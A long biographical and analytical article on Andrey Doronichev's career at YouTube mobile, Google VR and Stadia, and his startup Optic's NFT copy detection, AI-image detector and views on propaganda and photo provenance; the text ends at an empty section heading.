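# Andrey Doronichev: from YouTube mobile and Google Stadia to founding Optic

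## Career in Russia and at Google, to 2021

Andrey Doronichev is a Russian-born product manager and entrepreneur who ran YouTube's mobile product, worked on virtual reality and cloud gaming at Google, and founded the startup Optic in March 2022. Optic began by finding copies of NFTs (non-fungible tokens, unique blockchain entries that each point to a digital item, often an image). It then released AI or Not, a trained classifier that estimates from an image's pixels whether a generative model made it. People use such AI-image detectors to catch deepfakes, among other things. Deepfakes are synthetic or altered pictures, videos or recordings that show real people doing or saying things they never did. The company has since left content detection for drug discovery and now trades as BIOPTIC. Before Optic, Doronichev brought consumer products to market, most of them on phones, and had not worked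 on detection.

### Moscow and a text-message company

Doronichev studied at the Moscow Institute of Electronics and Mathematics from 1999 to 2005 and earned a master's degree in automated control systems. He began his career as a project manager at Golden Telecom, a Russian telephone and internet company. These details come from The Org's *Andrey Doronichev*, a career profile that cites no sources. He seems to have worked while he studied, since The Biotech Startups Podcast's interview *How I Turned Economic Chaos Into My Biggest Advantage* (2025) covers balancing the two. The interview also covers his academic setbacks, his way into Russia's early internet industry, and a mobile startup he built without outside investors.

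That startup was probably Mobile Finance Management Solutions, or MFMSolutions. According to The Org, Doronichev co-founded it, and it became Russia's leading provider of SMS services to financial organizations. The company's own documents confirm the business but not his role in it. MFMSolutions' *MFMS HPG PROTOCOL* (2018), a technical specification in Russian, describes a platform that clients use to send text messages. The firm changed its name from mfms to edna in 2020, and a later company history, *Connecting Brands and Consumers Via Digital Conversations*, says it began in 2005 with text messaging for banks and insurers.

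Neither document names a founder, and the history records no sale. In Business of Biotech's podcast interview *High-Throughput Discovery With Bioptic's Andrey Dobry*, Doronichev said he joined Google in 2007 after selling his previous company, but he named neither the company nor the buyer. He also said he had "a couple of startups" before Google, so the one he sold may not be MFMSolutions. The notes to his other interview also mention mobile apps and link to a guide to Java on phones, whereas MFMSolutions sold text messaging. The company's full name includes "mobile finance management," so it may have started with an app for handling money, which would explain the mismatch, but this is only a guess from the name. If he did sell MFMSolutions, it did well after he left, and by about 2022 it had 250 employees and handled more than four billion messages a month.

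The date of his emigration is just as uncertain. He told Business of Biotech in late 2024 that he had left Russia 20 years earlier. Taken literally, that means he left in 2004, before he finished his degree or MFMSolutions existed. The order of topics in The Biotech Startups Podcast is more plausible: the startup succeeded, he left as Russian politics changed, and he then got into Google with an unsolicited email asking for a job. That would put the move around 2006 or 2007. At some point he also co-founded RIPID, an agency that sold Czech property to Russian buyers.

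He also talked about Soviet censorship in *How to Build a Startup When Everything is Against You* (2025), an episode of The Biotech Startups Podcast. The episode notes connect his childhood of restricted information with his resilience and leadership style, but not with any interest in faked images.

### YouTube on the phone

When Doronichev joined Google, phones were poorly suited to watching video. YouTube launched its mobile site in June 2007, according to YouTube's *Press timeline*, with about 1,000 videos (YouTube, 2010). Most phones then could not play the Flash video on the main website, so the company had to convert each clip to a format they could play.

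Viewers also had to meet two more requirements, which YouTube (2008) explained in January of that year. Their phone had to support RTSP, a protocol for playing video as it arrives over the network, and their mobile carrier had to permit streaming. There was no common app platform either. The same announcement introduced a test version of a downloadable YouTube app in Java for a short list of handsets, including the Sony Ericsson K800 and the Nokia E65. A product manager in this field dealt with handset makers and phone companies as much as with viewers.

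Doronichev gives the order of launches as Nokia, then Android, then Apple's App Store. But the iPhone came with a YouTube app when it went on sale in the summer of 2007 (Search Engine Watch, *Google launches YouTube app for Windows Mobile and Nokia S60 phones*, 2009). Owners of the first Android phone, the T-Mobile G1, could watch YouTube before Google released its app for Nokia's S60 line in March 2009. Records from the time support his order only on a generous reading, in which the "Nokia version" was the Java test app of January 2008 and the Apple step was the app that YouTube wrote for itself in 2012.

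In *Watching Video on Windows Mobile and Nokia S60 Phones* (2009), YouTube promised that the new release of its app would start, search and load videos up to 90% faster than before, and would adjust picture quality to the connection. Doronichev did not present the release to the public. According to the blogger Sam's *Google releases YouTube mobile application* (2009), Google's announcement came from Andreas Tuerk, a product manager, and Stephen Spence, who worked on the software. Doronichev may still have contributed behind the scenes, but at least one other product manager was working on the app.

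In March 2010 Doronichev, then Group Product Manager, announced version 2.4 of the app in *New YouTube App for Windows Mobile and Nokia S60 phones*. By then people had installed the app on millions of devices, in 12 languages. He explained that the first release had few features because the team cared most about how quickly a person could open the app, find a video and start watching. In July he also announced a faster mobile site, as eWeek's *YouTube Mobile Site Is Updated for Speed* (2010) reported.

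#### The Apple negotiation

On September 11, 2012, Doronichev announced a new YouTube app for Apple's mobile devices in *Introducing a new YouTube app for your iPhone and iPod touch*, which he signed as Head of YouTube Mobile. This is the best-documented launch of his career. Until then, iPhone owners had used the YouTube app that came with the phone. Apple was about to drop that app from iOS 6, the next version of the iPhone's software (ABC News, *App of the Week*, 2012). YouTube's own engineers wrote the replacement, which added tens of thousands of videos, including official music videos.

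It also carried advertising, unlike Apple's version. For that reason, the technology writer Gruber (2012) had a hunch that both companies had wanted the split. PC Tech Magazine's *Finally YouTube launches its own iPhone app* (2012) inferred that they had coordinated the release, because it came a day before the expected launch of the iPhone 5.

Doronichev says he negotiated the App Store launch with Phil Schiller, then Apple's head of marketing. This is plausible, since he led YouTube's mobile product and Google had both revenue and the design of its own app at stake. But the evidence is his own word, in the interview and in Intro's *Andrey Doronichev*, a profile on a site where he sells 15-minute advice calls for $350. Press coverage from 2012 includes guesses about a deal but no account of who made it. Doronichev has not said what the two sides disagreed about or what either gave up.

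#### From zero to a billion

Doronichev says the app grew from no users to a billion. Google's published figures from those years are for views, not users, and one person can watch many videos a day. YouTube reported more than 100 million mobile playbacks a day in July 2010, about as many as the whole website had served daily when Google bought it in 2006. In his iPhone announcement 26 months later, Doronichev reported 1 billion mobile views a day. If the two counts are comparable, mobile viewing nearly tripled each year, slightly faster than in 2009, when playbacks rose by 160%.

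YouTube must have reached a billion mobile *users* later. YouTube (2012) put mobile at just over a quarter of all viewing in December of that year, after the iPhone app had spent two months as the most popular free app in Apple's store. YouTube did not announce a billion monthly users across all devices until March 2013. The "zero" is also imprecise, because the mobile site opened in the year he joined and the iPhone's built-in app did not depend on him. Mobile use did grow enormously, and he held senior product jobs during the fastest growth that the figures cover, but "zero to a billion" spans a longer period than the launches he describes. Some of the growth would have happened under anyone, as people bought smartphones and faster data plans.

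Other people built much of the app. Doronichev says that it started with a couple of engineers and that the team then persuaded Google to fund it. He names Dave Burke, later a leader of Android, as his engineering manager, and mentions another who went on to the protein-design company Cradle. Apple and Google had both put YouTube on phones by the end of 2007, so the host of Business of Biotech overstated the role of Doronichev's teams when he suggested that without them YouTube might still be a desktop product.

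In October 2007 YouTube launched Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with a library of copyrighted works. Doronichev has since explained what Optic built by comparing it to Content ID. He ran YouTube's mobile product, though, and credits a co-founder with the research experience in that kind of high-speed matching.

### Virtual reality

Doronichev next worked in Google's virtual and augmented reality group. On Intro, he calls himself its founding product manager and lists Cardboard, Daydream, Tilt Brush and YouTube VR among the products he launched.

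Cardboard, which Google showed in June 2014, was a very cheap virtual reality headset made of folded cardboard and two lenses. The user slid in a phone, which showed a slightly different picture to each eye. Daydream followed in 2016 as a more polished version, with a fabric headset, a hand controller and a list of approved phones. Google stopped selling the headset in 2019. Tilt Brush was a program for painting in three-dimensional space with hand controllers, and it needed a headset connected to a powerful computer. YouTube VR let people watch video in a headset.

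Doronichev launched these products but did not invent them. David Coz and Damien Henry, two engineers at Google's Paris office, made the first Cardboard as a side project. Tilt Brush came from Skillman & Hackett, a small studio that Google bought in 2015. After a product is invented, a product manager decides what it should do, who it is for and when it is ready, and gets engineers, designers and outside partners to agree. Doronichev does not say how much of this he did for each product. According to his profile on The Org, he led the development of virtual reality technology; Cardboard is the only product it highlights. His experience with phone makers would have been most useful on Cardboard and Daydream, where Google again depended on other companies' hardware.

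### Stadia

In cloud gaming, a server in a data center runs the game, receives the player's button presses, and streams the picture to their screen. The player needs no console, but the round trip to the server has to be fast enough that they don't notice the delay.

Google announced Stadia, its cloud gaming service, in March 2019 and opened it to the public that November. Doronichev was a director of product. He says he led more than 200 product managers, designers and engineers as a director at Google, but he doesn't say how many worked on Stadia. John Justice, a vice president who joined Google in 2019, held the more senior role of head of product, as 80 Level's *Stadia Head of Product Left Google* reported when Justice left.

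Doronichev was one of the people who spoke publicly for Stadia. In July 2019 he took questions on Reddit from players who feared losing games they had paid for but could not own on disc. He compared the change to music's move from CDs to streaming, which had raised similar worries. In another session in November, days before the launch, he confirmed that several advertised features would arrive only afterward.

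Stadia never attracted the audience that Google wanted. In February 2021 Google closed the internal studios that were to make exclusive games for the service and turned to games from outside publishers. Jade Raymond, who had led the studios, left, and Justice left a few months later.

### A Russian-language audience

By this time Doronichev also had a following largely independent of Google's marketing. He wrote a blog about work and careers in Silicon Valley under the name @dobry ("kind" in Russian). On March 27, 2019, eight days after Google announced Stadia, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny recommended the blog to his Instagram followers. Navalny (2019) praised the posts as a truthful account of how business works in the Valley and said Doronichev had "helped build" YouTube on the phone, which is less credit than he often gets.

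In 2020 Doronichev co-founded Mesto, a nonprofit community for Russian-speaking entrepreneurs around the world. According to The Org, its purpose is to help members build products and grow professionally.

### When he left Google

Doronichev told Business of Biotech that he spent 13 years at Google, which, counting from 2007, would mean he left in 2020. The press reported his departure in September 2021. The podcast's host also says 2021, but this is weak evidence because the same introduction says Doronichev stayed on at YouTube after Google acquired it. Google bought YouTube in 2006, before Doronichev worked there.

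The later date is still better supported, because reports from the time are stronger evidence than a round number he recalled three years afterward. The two may not conflict, since someone who joined in the last months of 2007 and left in September 2021 would have completed 13 years but not 14. If the later date is right, he started Mesto while still at Google and stayed for some months after the Stadia studios closed.

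Doronichev says he left because the big problems in his part of the industry felt solved, though the closure may have made leaving easier. He took a break and founded Optic about half a year after leaving. Google shut Stadia down in January 2023 and refunded players for the games they had bought.

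## Founding Optic to find copied NFTs

Doronichev founded Optic in San Francisco in March 2022 with two AI researchers, Roman Doronin and Vlad Vinogradov. The two had already built EORA Data Lab, an AI studio that designed neural networks for finding images and worked for PepsiCo, Nestlé and Yandex, according to FinSMEs' *Optic Raises US$11M in Seed Financing* (2022). At Optic, Doronichev became chief executive, Doronin ran product and Vinogradov ran technology. Some accounts give 2021 as the founding year, possibly because they relied on The Block's *NFT fraud fighters Optic raise $11 million in seed funding round* (2022), which had the wrong year until The Block corrected it.

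Doronichev told Business of Biotech that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made him start the company and raise money "way earlier" than he otherwise would have. He was still weighing product ideas, but he expected engineers from Ukraine, and Russians fleeing Putin's regime, to need jobs, and a funded company could hire them. Hiring them helped Optic too, because many had worked for large technology companies or Kyiv startups and would normally have been hard to recruit. Some of his senior staff came to the United States as refugees from Ukraine.

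He has also named wartime propaganda as a motive, though the war explains the timing of Optic's founding better than its product. In the same interview he described the early company as a small research team "with not very clear mandate," looking for industries that could use its skill in fast search. Optic's first large customer was in the NFT trade.

### Copymints

A blockchain guarantees that each NFT is a unique entry in the ledger and records who owns it, but it does not check the image the entry points to. Anyone can save a picture from an existing collection and "mint" it as a new entry, which is just as unique as the old one. The Los Angeles County Museum of Art (LACMA) encountered this problem in its own work with blockchains. It noted that even a tiny difference makes an image a different digital object, so finding copies takes a search engine that recognizes similar pictures.

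Traders call a copied NFT a copymint. In December 2021, two groups copied the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of cartoon apes, the cheapest of which then cost about $220,000. Both groups flipped the pictures so that the apes faced left and minted them under the name PHAYC, according to CoinDesk's *NFT Project Bored Ape Yacht Club Spawns ‘Left-Facing’ Copycats* (2021). One group gave away the first 8,500 and made about 60 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) from the remaining 1,496. The other started hours later, gave none away and took in 500 ETH, or about $1.8 million. OpenSea, then the largest NFT marketplace, banned both collections, and they moved to its rivals Mintable and Rarible.

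Many PHAYC buyers knew it was a joke. But someone trying to deceive people would have followed the same steps, and perhaps also changed the colors or the size.

Nobody knows exactly how common copymints were. *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem* (2021) compared nearly 10 million NFT images across collections and found 59,425 closely matching pairs. The researchers checked 100 of those pairs by eye and judged 90 visually identical. In February 2022, OpenSea said that more than 80% of the NFTs made with its free minting option were counterfeits or spam, according to ForkLog's *Optic’s NFT-content-recognition project raises $11 million*.

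### How the matching works

In May 2022 OpenSea announced that it would scan every NFT on its site for copies and have people review the results. Optic supplied technology for this. According to crypto.news' *OpenSea integrates tool to fish out fake NFTs*, OpenSea approached Optic, which set up a dedicated team within a few months. The system had a neural network specialized for NFT images, a tool for moderators, and a connection that let OpenSea check new items as they arrived.

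Optic revealed little else about its method. Scale AI, which also supplied OpenSea with copymint detection, described its own system in more detail. The general design is well known from research.

It starts by turning each image into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. Engineers train the network to give similar numbers to an image and its altered copies, and different numbers to unrelated images. A mirrored picture of an ape therefore has nearly the same fingerprint as the original, even though most of its pixels have moved.

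The system stores the fingerprints of authentic images in an index and searches it for the closest matches to each new image. Comparing every new image with every stored one would take too long, so large systems use approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the index. Doronichev later confirmed that Optic's engine broadly worked this way, searching very quickly for similar vectors (lists of numbers). In August 2022 its index held over 30 million images from 3,334 collections, according to VeradiVerdict's *NFT*, a newsletter by Paul Veradittakit, a partner at the investment firm Pantera Capital.

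Even a completely original image is closer to some images than to others, so the system needs a threshold for what counts as a match. Optic showed the similarity between images as a percentage. In CoinDesk's *AI-Based Startup Optic Raises $11M to Put the ‘NF’ in NFTs* (2022), Doronichev said that a score under 95% probably meant inspired or derivative art rather than a counterfeit. He did not explain how Optic calculated the score or how often a score above 95% was wrong.

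That error rate matters a great deal at this scale. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark, tested fingerprinting methods at a threshold that only one in 10 million unrelated pairs would pass. The best method caught 75.5% of altered images. With 30 million images in the index, that threshold would still produce an average of three false matches for every new image, although a few generic pictures would probably cause most of them.

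The benchmark did not cover Optic, and some of the alterations it tested are harder to catch than a typical copymint. Flips are easy to catch because software can also compare the mirrored and rotated versions of a fingerprint. Finding an original that fills only part of a larger picture is much harder, and Optic was still working on this in August 2022. Genuine Bored Apes share a template and look alike, so a threshold that suits photographs may not suit NFT collections like this one.

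Many systems then run a slower automatic check on the likely matches, comparing small details of the two images. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) describes this two-stage design. Optic did not say whether it ran this second check. It sent matches to OpenSea's moderators, who ruled on ambiguous cases, updated the set of authentic images and could turn their policies into automatic actions. "Optic isn't an enforcement business," Doronichev told CoinDesk. Artists could also use a free Optic tool to see how many copies of their collection existed and how much the copyists had earned, according to Gen.xyz.

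A match shows that two images are alike, but not which came first or who owns the rights. OpenSea dealt with this by treating its verified collections as the authentic ones. In *An Update on Verification and Copymint Prevention*, from later in 2022, OpenSea invited accounts to apply for verification once their collections had traded more than 75 ETH, down from 100 ETH in May. Artists whose collections traded less than that probably got little protection from the system, however well the matching worked.

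#### The comparison with Content ID

Doronichev's comparison of Optic with Content ID works well for copymints, since both systems look for copies of known works and leave the response to someone else's policy. But he also described Content ID as deciding whether a video shows cats or violence, which is classification and needs no original to compare against. The difference became important when Optic turned to AI-generated images, because a newly generated picture may have no original in any index.

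The comparison also made his earlier work sound more impressive. FinSMEs, whose wording seems to follow the company's announcement, wrote that he led YouTube's mobile team when YouTube built Content ID. VeradiVerdict went further and said that he had worked on building it. The FinSMEs version is safer, since he joined Google only in the year that Content ID launched.

### The seed round

On July 20, 2022, Optic announced that it had raised $11 million in a seed round, usually a startup's first large investment. Kleiner Perkins, an old Silicon Valley venture firm, and Pantera Capital, which specializes in cryptocurrency, led the round. Greylock Partners, Lattice Capital, OpenSea, Circle, Polygon, CoinDCX, Neon DAO and Flamingo DAO also invested. Optic planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure, hiring, new tools and a "decentralized protocol" that it did not describe in detail.

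OpenSea was both Optic's largest customer and a part owner. Shiva Rajaraman, one of OpenSea's product executives, said that Optic was more responsive and more accurate at matching than the other services OpenSea had evaluated. OpenSea had used the product, but it also stood to gain if Optic looked good.

Doronichev later dated the round to "the very beginning of 2022," at the peak of the venture market. If the war made him raise the money, he started in late February at the earliest. Perhaps the investors committed in the spring and Optic waited until July to announce the round.

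Optic had $11 million for its work on NFTs. Later profiles put its total funding at $12 million, probably because of a second investment. FounderNest's *Optic*, an entry in a company database, gives the $12 million total and lists a $1 million seed investment on April 10, 2025. VCBacked's *Optic* (2025) lists the same investment but gives $1 million as the company's total funding, which leaves out the 2022 round.

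### Checking Optic's numbers

Optic's figures from 2022 are fairly consistent. The company said it processed millions of new NFTs a day. Veradittakit put the number at over 5 million, or 2 terabytes of data, which is about 400 kilobytes per item, a normal size for an image file. Crypto.news reported a higher capacity of up to 300 items a second and 25 million a day. Those two rates are also consistent, since 300 a second is just under 26 million a day.

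According to that account, Optic helped cut the time between a copymint's creation and its removal to 400 milliseconds, but that is probably how long one search took. OpenSea itself claimed only that it could remove copies of verified collections within two hours, and it still listed removal at the moment of creation as a goal.

Doronichev's claims in 2023 are harder to believe. In Decential's *Google’s Product Director Turned Web3 Founder Andrey Doronichev*, he said that Optic's technology "detects millions of fake digital items per second" for marketplaces such as OpenSea. Even one million a second would be more than 3,000 times the capacity that crypto.news reported for all images, fake or not. He also said that Optic had found over 100 million counterfeit NFTs. At a million a second, finding 100 million would take less than two minutes. He may have meant "per day," or he may have been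 counting comparisons between images, which could easily reach millions a second.

The total of 100 million is possible. At 5 million items a day, Optic would have processed about 1.8 billion in a year, and 100 million is between 5% and 6% of that. OpenSea's figure for its free minting option suggests an even higher share of junk. However, *Cybersquatting in Web3* (2025) examined over 220,000 collections and found 8,019 with names that imitated popular projects, containing about 5.5 million tokens, roughly a twentieth of Doronichev's number. This doesn't disprove his claim, because the study looked for copied names and Optic looked for copied images. But he did not say whether Optic counted rescanned items more than once, or how many of the matches a person had confirmed, so "over 100 million possible copies" would be a safer description.

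### The fall of the NFT market

The NFT market was already shrinking when Optic announced its funding. Trading across NFT marketplaces totaled $1.04 billion in June 2022, 74% less than in May, and OpenSea was laying off a fifth of its staff. *Trading volume on top NFT marketplace OpenSea down 99% in USD* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) reported that OpenSea's daily trading had dropped from a record $2.7 billion on May 1 to $9.34 million on August 28.

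OpenSea objected that this compared its best day ever with one of its worst. It preferred to count in ether, which leaves out the fall in ether's price, and by that measure monthly trading fell 62% between May and July. Counting in ether is a fairer measure of how much people were trading, but the fall in dollars matters more for a company that pays salaries in dollars.

The market did not recover. OpenSea had traded more than $2 billion a month for nine months in a row in 2021 and 2022, but only about $170 million in December 2023, according to Blockworks' *NFT volume fell $14.5B in 2023*. Optic had estimated in 2022 that about 90% of NFT trading took place on OpenSea. By May 2023, OpenSea's share was 27% and the newer marketplace Blur had 65%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported.

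This was bad for Optic, which had built its main product for OpenSea. With less trading, copyists had less to gain, and marketplaces had less income to spend on catching them. Neither company has published what OpenSea paid, so the damage is hard to measure. Dealroom's database entry *Optic* estimates the company's 2022 revenue at under $1 million. Doronichev gives a more positive account, saying that in mid-2023 the detection of copied art had revenue and customers and was "looking pretty good." He does not blame the market for his decision to drop it. Both accounts could be true, since a product can have paying customers and still earn too little for a company that has raised $11 million. In his 2023 interview with Decential, he was already talking about customers outside the NFT trade, such as dating apps and social networks that might want to check profile photos.

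## Why he turned to AI-generated content, in his own words

Doronichev's fullest known statement of why he worked on AI-generated content is in Decential's *Google’s Product Director Turned Web3 Founder Andrey Doronichev Warns*, the 2023 interview in which he mentioned dating apps and social networks as possible customers. The interview was mainly about propaganda. The article is undated, but in it he mentions AutoGPT, a program released at the end of March 2023. It does not mention the chief executive who took over AI or Not that October, so he probably gave the interview between those dates.

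### Propaganda without troll farms

Doronichev went into big technology companies believing that the world would have no "dark corners" if anyone could distribute information. The Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in December 2010 while he was working on YouTube for phones, seemed to prove him right. But people then used the same tools as weapons. According to Decential, he saw society begin to splinter, "partly because of his own doing," though this is the reporter's summary and it is hard to tell how much blame he accepted. His known jobs at YouTube involved getting video onto phones, not choosing which videos to recommend.

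Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the worry personal. Doronichev said he had seen "propaganda and completely false narratives" move Russian society to attack innocent people in their homes. This is stronger evidence of the harm lies can do than of the harm AI can do, because the Russian government relied mostly on state television. In March 2022 it also made spreading "false information" about the army a crime with a sentence of up to 15 years. The best-known deepfake of those weeks, a video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, failed. Ukrainians ridiculed its poor picture and sound, and Zelensky quickly dismissed it as a "childish provocation," as Fortune (2022) reported in the month that Doronichev founded Optic.

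Doronichev based his case for detecting AI-generated content on a forecast. He said AI had mainly recommended and distributed what people made, but would now make the content too, and anyone could produce a photorealistic picture of anything and send it around the world. He thought cost and ease of access had changed most in the past year. The interview's headline has the phrase "deep to cheap fakes" for this shift. Doronichev was talking about deepfakes that had become cheap to make, whereas researchers usually use "cheap fake" for fakes that require no AI, such as a slowed-down video or an old photo with a false caption.

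He applied the same reasoning to whole campaigns. State-sponsored election meddling used to take "thousands of people employed by troll farms," offices where staff post under false names. AutoGPT let a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out with little supervision. With programs like it, he said, a campaign could have hundreds of thousands of AI agents writing ads narrowly targeted at vulnerable groups. He compared this to Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that used data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles for political advertising, and said its methods were now available to everyone.

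He overstated the old cost. The best-documented troll farm, the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg, employed hundreds of people, according to the American indictment of February 2018. By July 2016 it had assigned more than 80 of them to its work on the United States. Cheaper content also does not solve a propagandist's problem of reaching and persuading people. Eady and colleagues (2023) matched the agency's Twitter posts with surveys of American users and found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. They found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

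Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports his prediction about labor better than his fear about results. In April 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. Claude wrote comments and decided whether each account should like, share or ignore a post, which is close to what Doronichev had imagined. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines a Russian-linked news site that began rewriting articles with a language model. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and they stayed about as persuasive as before. Some campaigns still employ many people, however. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese operation with hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts.

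Targeting also seems to matter less than he assumed. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and found that tailoring the arguments to each person added little, while training and instructing a model to persuade made a much bigger difference. Participants had agreed to the conversations, so the results may not carry over to ads. AI agents have also improved a lot since most of these campaigns ran, so the poor reach of an operation in 2025 is weak evidence of what one could do now.

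### What he called an existential threat

The "existential threat" Doronichev described was people using AI to manipulate others. Decential reports that he feared technologies "falling into the wrong hands" and turning neighbors against one another. The agents in his example follow a campaigner's instructions. In discussions of AI, the term usually refers to the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future, often because of AI systems that nobody can stop. The word "existential" may be the reporter's, since it does not appear in the quotations.

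Doronichev said the scariest outcome was that people would have no way to tell truth from lies. He expected that "soon enough, we won't believe anything we see online." This differs from a fear that people will believe fakes, because a public that believes nothing also ignores real evidence. A politician caught on camera can say the video is AI-generated, and better fakes make that excuse more plausible even when the video is real.

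Doronichev has no known statements in English or Russian about loss of control of AI, AI regulation or job losses. He came closest to discussing job losses on Business of Biotech, where he said that he was building tools for scientists and had never claimed his technology would replace them. He also predicted that every drug company would be an AI company within 10 years, and that models would make decisions "not even human-driven," but he treated this as progress. AI or Not's *Press about us* lists another interview with him, about AI's effect on the authenticity of content and the future of digital media. Its title suggests that he discussed much the same topics as in the Decential interview.

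Decential's later article *AI or Not* profiles Anatoly Kvitnitsky, the Ukrainian-American investor who became the tool's chief executive in October 2023. It says that he and Doronichev had "a shared interest in the existential threat of AI," but the dangers it describes are election lies, cloned voices and forged documents. It also gives Kvitnitsky's opinion that President Biden's executive order on AI was "a little too late." He argued that open-source models without safeguards were already in circulation and that no regulation could recall them.

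### A ledger for every photograph

Doronichev's long-term remedy was to prove which pictures are real. He imagined a blockchain that would cover every photo taken in the world. When someone took a picture with an iPhone, the phone would record a cryptographic signature of it on the blockchain, where nobody could change it.

He did not explain the mechanics, but standard cryptography suggests how it would work. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera first reduces the file to a hash, a fixed-length number that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes. A secure chip signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the camera. The camera then sends the hash and signature to the ledger, which adds the time. When an editor later receives the file from a stranger, her software computes the hash again, finds it in the ledger, and checks the signature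 with the camera's public key, a matching number that anyone can look up. If the signature is valid, she knows that this camera signed exactly this file, no later than the recorded time. If someone has edited the picture, the hash is different and the ledger has no entry for it.

The ledger also has no entry for a copy that a website has merely shrunk. A practical system therefore needs signed records of each edit, or a search for similar images like the one Optic built for NFTs. That search could lead the editor from the shrunken copy to the original's entry, if someone had stored the original's fingerprint. Doronichev seems to have wanted both. He described a magnifying glass for image files that would show, for example, that a picture first appeared in The New York Times, someone then altered it in Photoshop, and the image generator DALL-E later changed the background. He said Optic already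 answered such questions "about every media item on the Internet," but its index covered only a tiny fraction of them.

People take roughly two trillion photos a year, or more than 60,000 a second, far more than a blockchain like Ethereum could record one by one. Software can reduce this problem by combining thousands of hashes into a single hash and recording only that one. Each photographer keeps a short proof that their picture was in the batch.

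Trust is a harder problem. Doronichev called the ledger "trustless," a blockchain term meaning that users need not rely on any one company to keep honest records. But someone, probably the manufacturers, must still say which keys belong to real cameras. He also said that "proof of work" would help establish authenticity. Proof of work is the computing race that Bitcoin uses to decide who adds the next block. It makes old entries hard to rewrite, but it doesn't show that a photo was genuine when it was added.

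The main objection is that a signature identifies the device, not the scene. A forger can get a valid signature by photographing an AI-generated picture on a good screen or by staging a scene. Unsigned images also remain undecided, including every photo taken before the system existed and every photo from cameras that don't take part. AI-image detectors are the obvious fallback for those, but The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found them too inaccurate to trust completely.

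A defender of the ledger can answer that it doesn't need to settle every case. Some cameras measure depth, which makes a flat screen easier to spot, and knowing the device and time gives investigators something to check. A photo agency that signs all its work can prove its pictures are its own, even if most images online remain unsigned. The recorded time would also expose an old photo presented as new, which a detector can't do because the photo is real. Doronichev claimed only "a reasonable authenticity." If he worried that people would stop believing true things, proving that real photos are real helps more directly than detecting fakes.

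Much of this already existed, without a blockchain, when he gave the interview. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for signed provenance records that are stored in the file and list its edits. Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon have since built signing into some of their cameras. Google's Pixel 10, a mass-market phone released in 2025, signs every photo taken with its standard camera app. Apple's own camera app, the one in Doronichev's example, did not do so that year. In September 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture by misusing its multiple-exposure mode, and the company suspended the service and revoked its certificates. Many websites also strip the records out. When The Washington Post uploaded a labeled AI video to eight platforms in October 2025, only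 YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. A California law will require large platforms to show provenance data from 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer signing from 2028. As of 2026, signing works for some photographers and newsrooms, but most pictures that people see online still have no usable record.

### Two accounts of why he left Google

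Decential says that Doronichev joined big technology companies "to liberate information" and left "to authenticate information." These are also the reporter's words, and the dates don't support a literal reading. Doronichev left Google in 2021, but the same article says his fears "crystalized" when Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, so the war cannot explain why he resigned.

On Business of Biotech, more than a year later, he gave a less dramatic explanation, that the big problems in his field felt solved. At Google, he said, "we are sort of inventing new problems to solve." After he left, he found it hard to do nothing and wanted to be at the front of the coming wave of machine learning. With no clear mandate, Optic tried its fast search on digital art, on AI-generated driving licenses that people uploaded to banks, and eventually on molecules. He said the team looked for industries with a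 lot of data and capital but too few AI specialists, which is a sensible way to choose a market but unrelated to defending the truth.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone who thinks everyone can now get information might well decide that the next problem is knowing whether to believe it. A founder can also worry about propaganda while selling to banks, since a similar detector could examine a fake license or a fake news photo.

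Still, what he and others said at other times fits the later account better. When Optic announced its funding in July 2022, five months into the war, Doronichev talked to CoinDesk about "fraud and trust issues in the NFT space" and did not mention propaganda in the published interview, though he was promoting an NFT product and had reason to stay on that subject. The profile of Kvitnitsky also traces AI or Not to NFT authentication, and credits Kvitnitsky with the belief that such tools should tackle bigger problems, such as misinformation in politics and war. That may be too generous to him, because Doronichev had already made the same argument in his own interview. The most telling evidence is Doronichev's answer when Business of Biotech asked what the war had meant for his business. He talked about the danger to partners in Ukraine, hiring, and fundraising, but did not say that propaganda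 had shaped what Optic built.

Each version also suited its audience. Decential introduced him as a "Web3 founder," and its readers were likely to welcome a moral purpose that led to a blockchain. Biotech executives needed a reason to take a newcomer seriously, and he gave them one by describing a general technology that had already worked elsewhere. In both interviews, he presented his current product as the most important thing he could be working on. In 2023 he said it was "really important we defend the idea of truth," and by the later interview he and his co-founders had concluded that nothing mattered more than helping researchers find drugs.

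His concern about propaganda was probably sincere, given his background and how strongly he spoke about the war in both interviews. But it seems to have become a reason for Optic's work only after the company had a technology and was looking for uses for it.

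## AI or Not in outside tests, and Optic's move to drug discovery

Optic released AI or Not as a free website in 2023, while it was still selling image matching to NFT marketplaces. Users uploaded a picture or pasted its link, and within seconds the site classified it as made by AI or by a human. For AI images, it also named the program likely responsible. It covered the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, as well as GANs (generative adversarial networks), an older technique known for realistic faces of people who don't exist. In June 2023, PetaPixel's *‘AI or Not’ is a Free Web App* quoted Optic's mission as bringing "transparency to the media on blockchains," so the company still seems to have had NFT customers in mind.

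Optic claimed that AI or Not was 95% accurate, according to The Decoder's *Optics AI or Not is free and can detect AI-generated images*. By then the tool could also check music and other audio, and businesses could connect their own software to it. The 95% is hard to interpret without knowing which images Optic tested and how many were real.

### How the classifier learns

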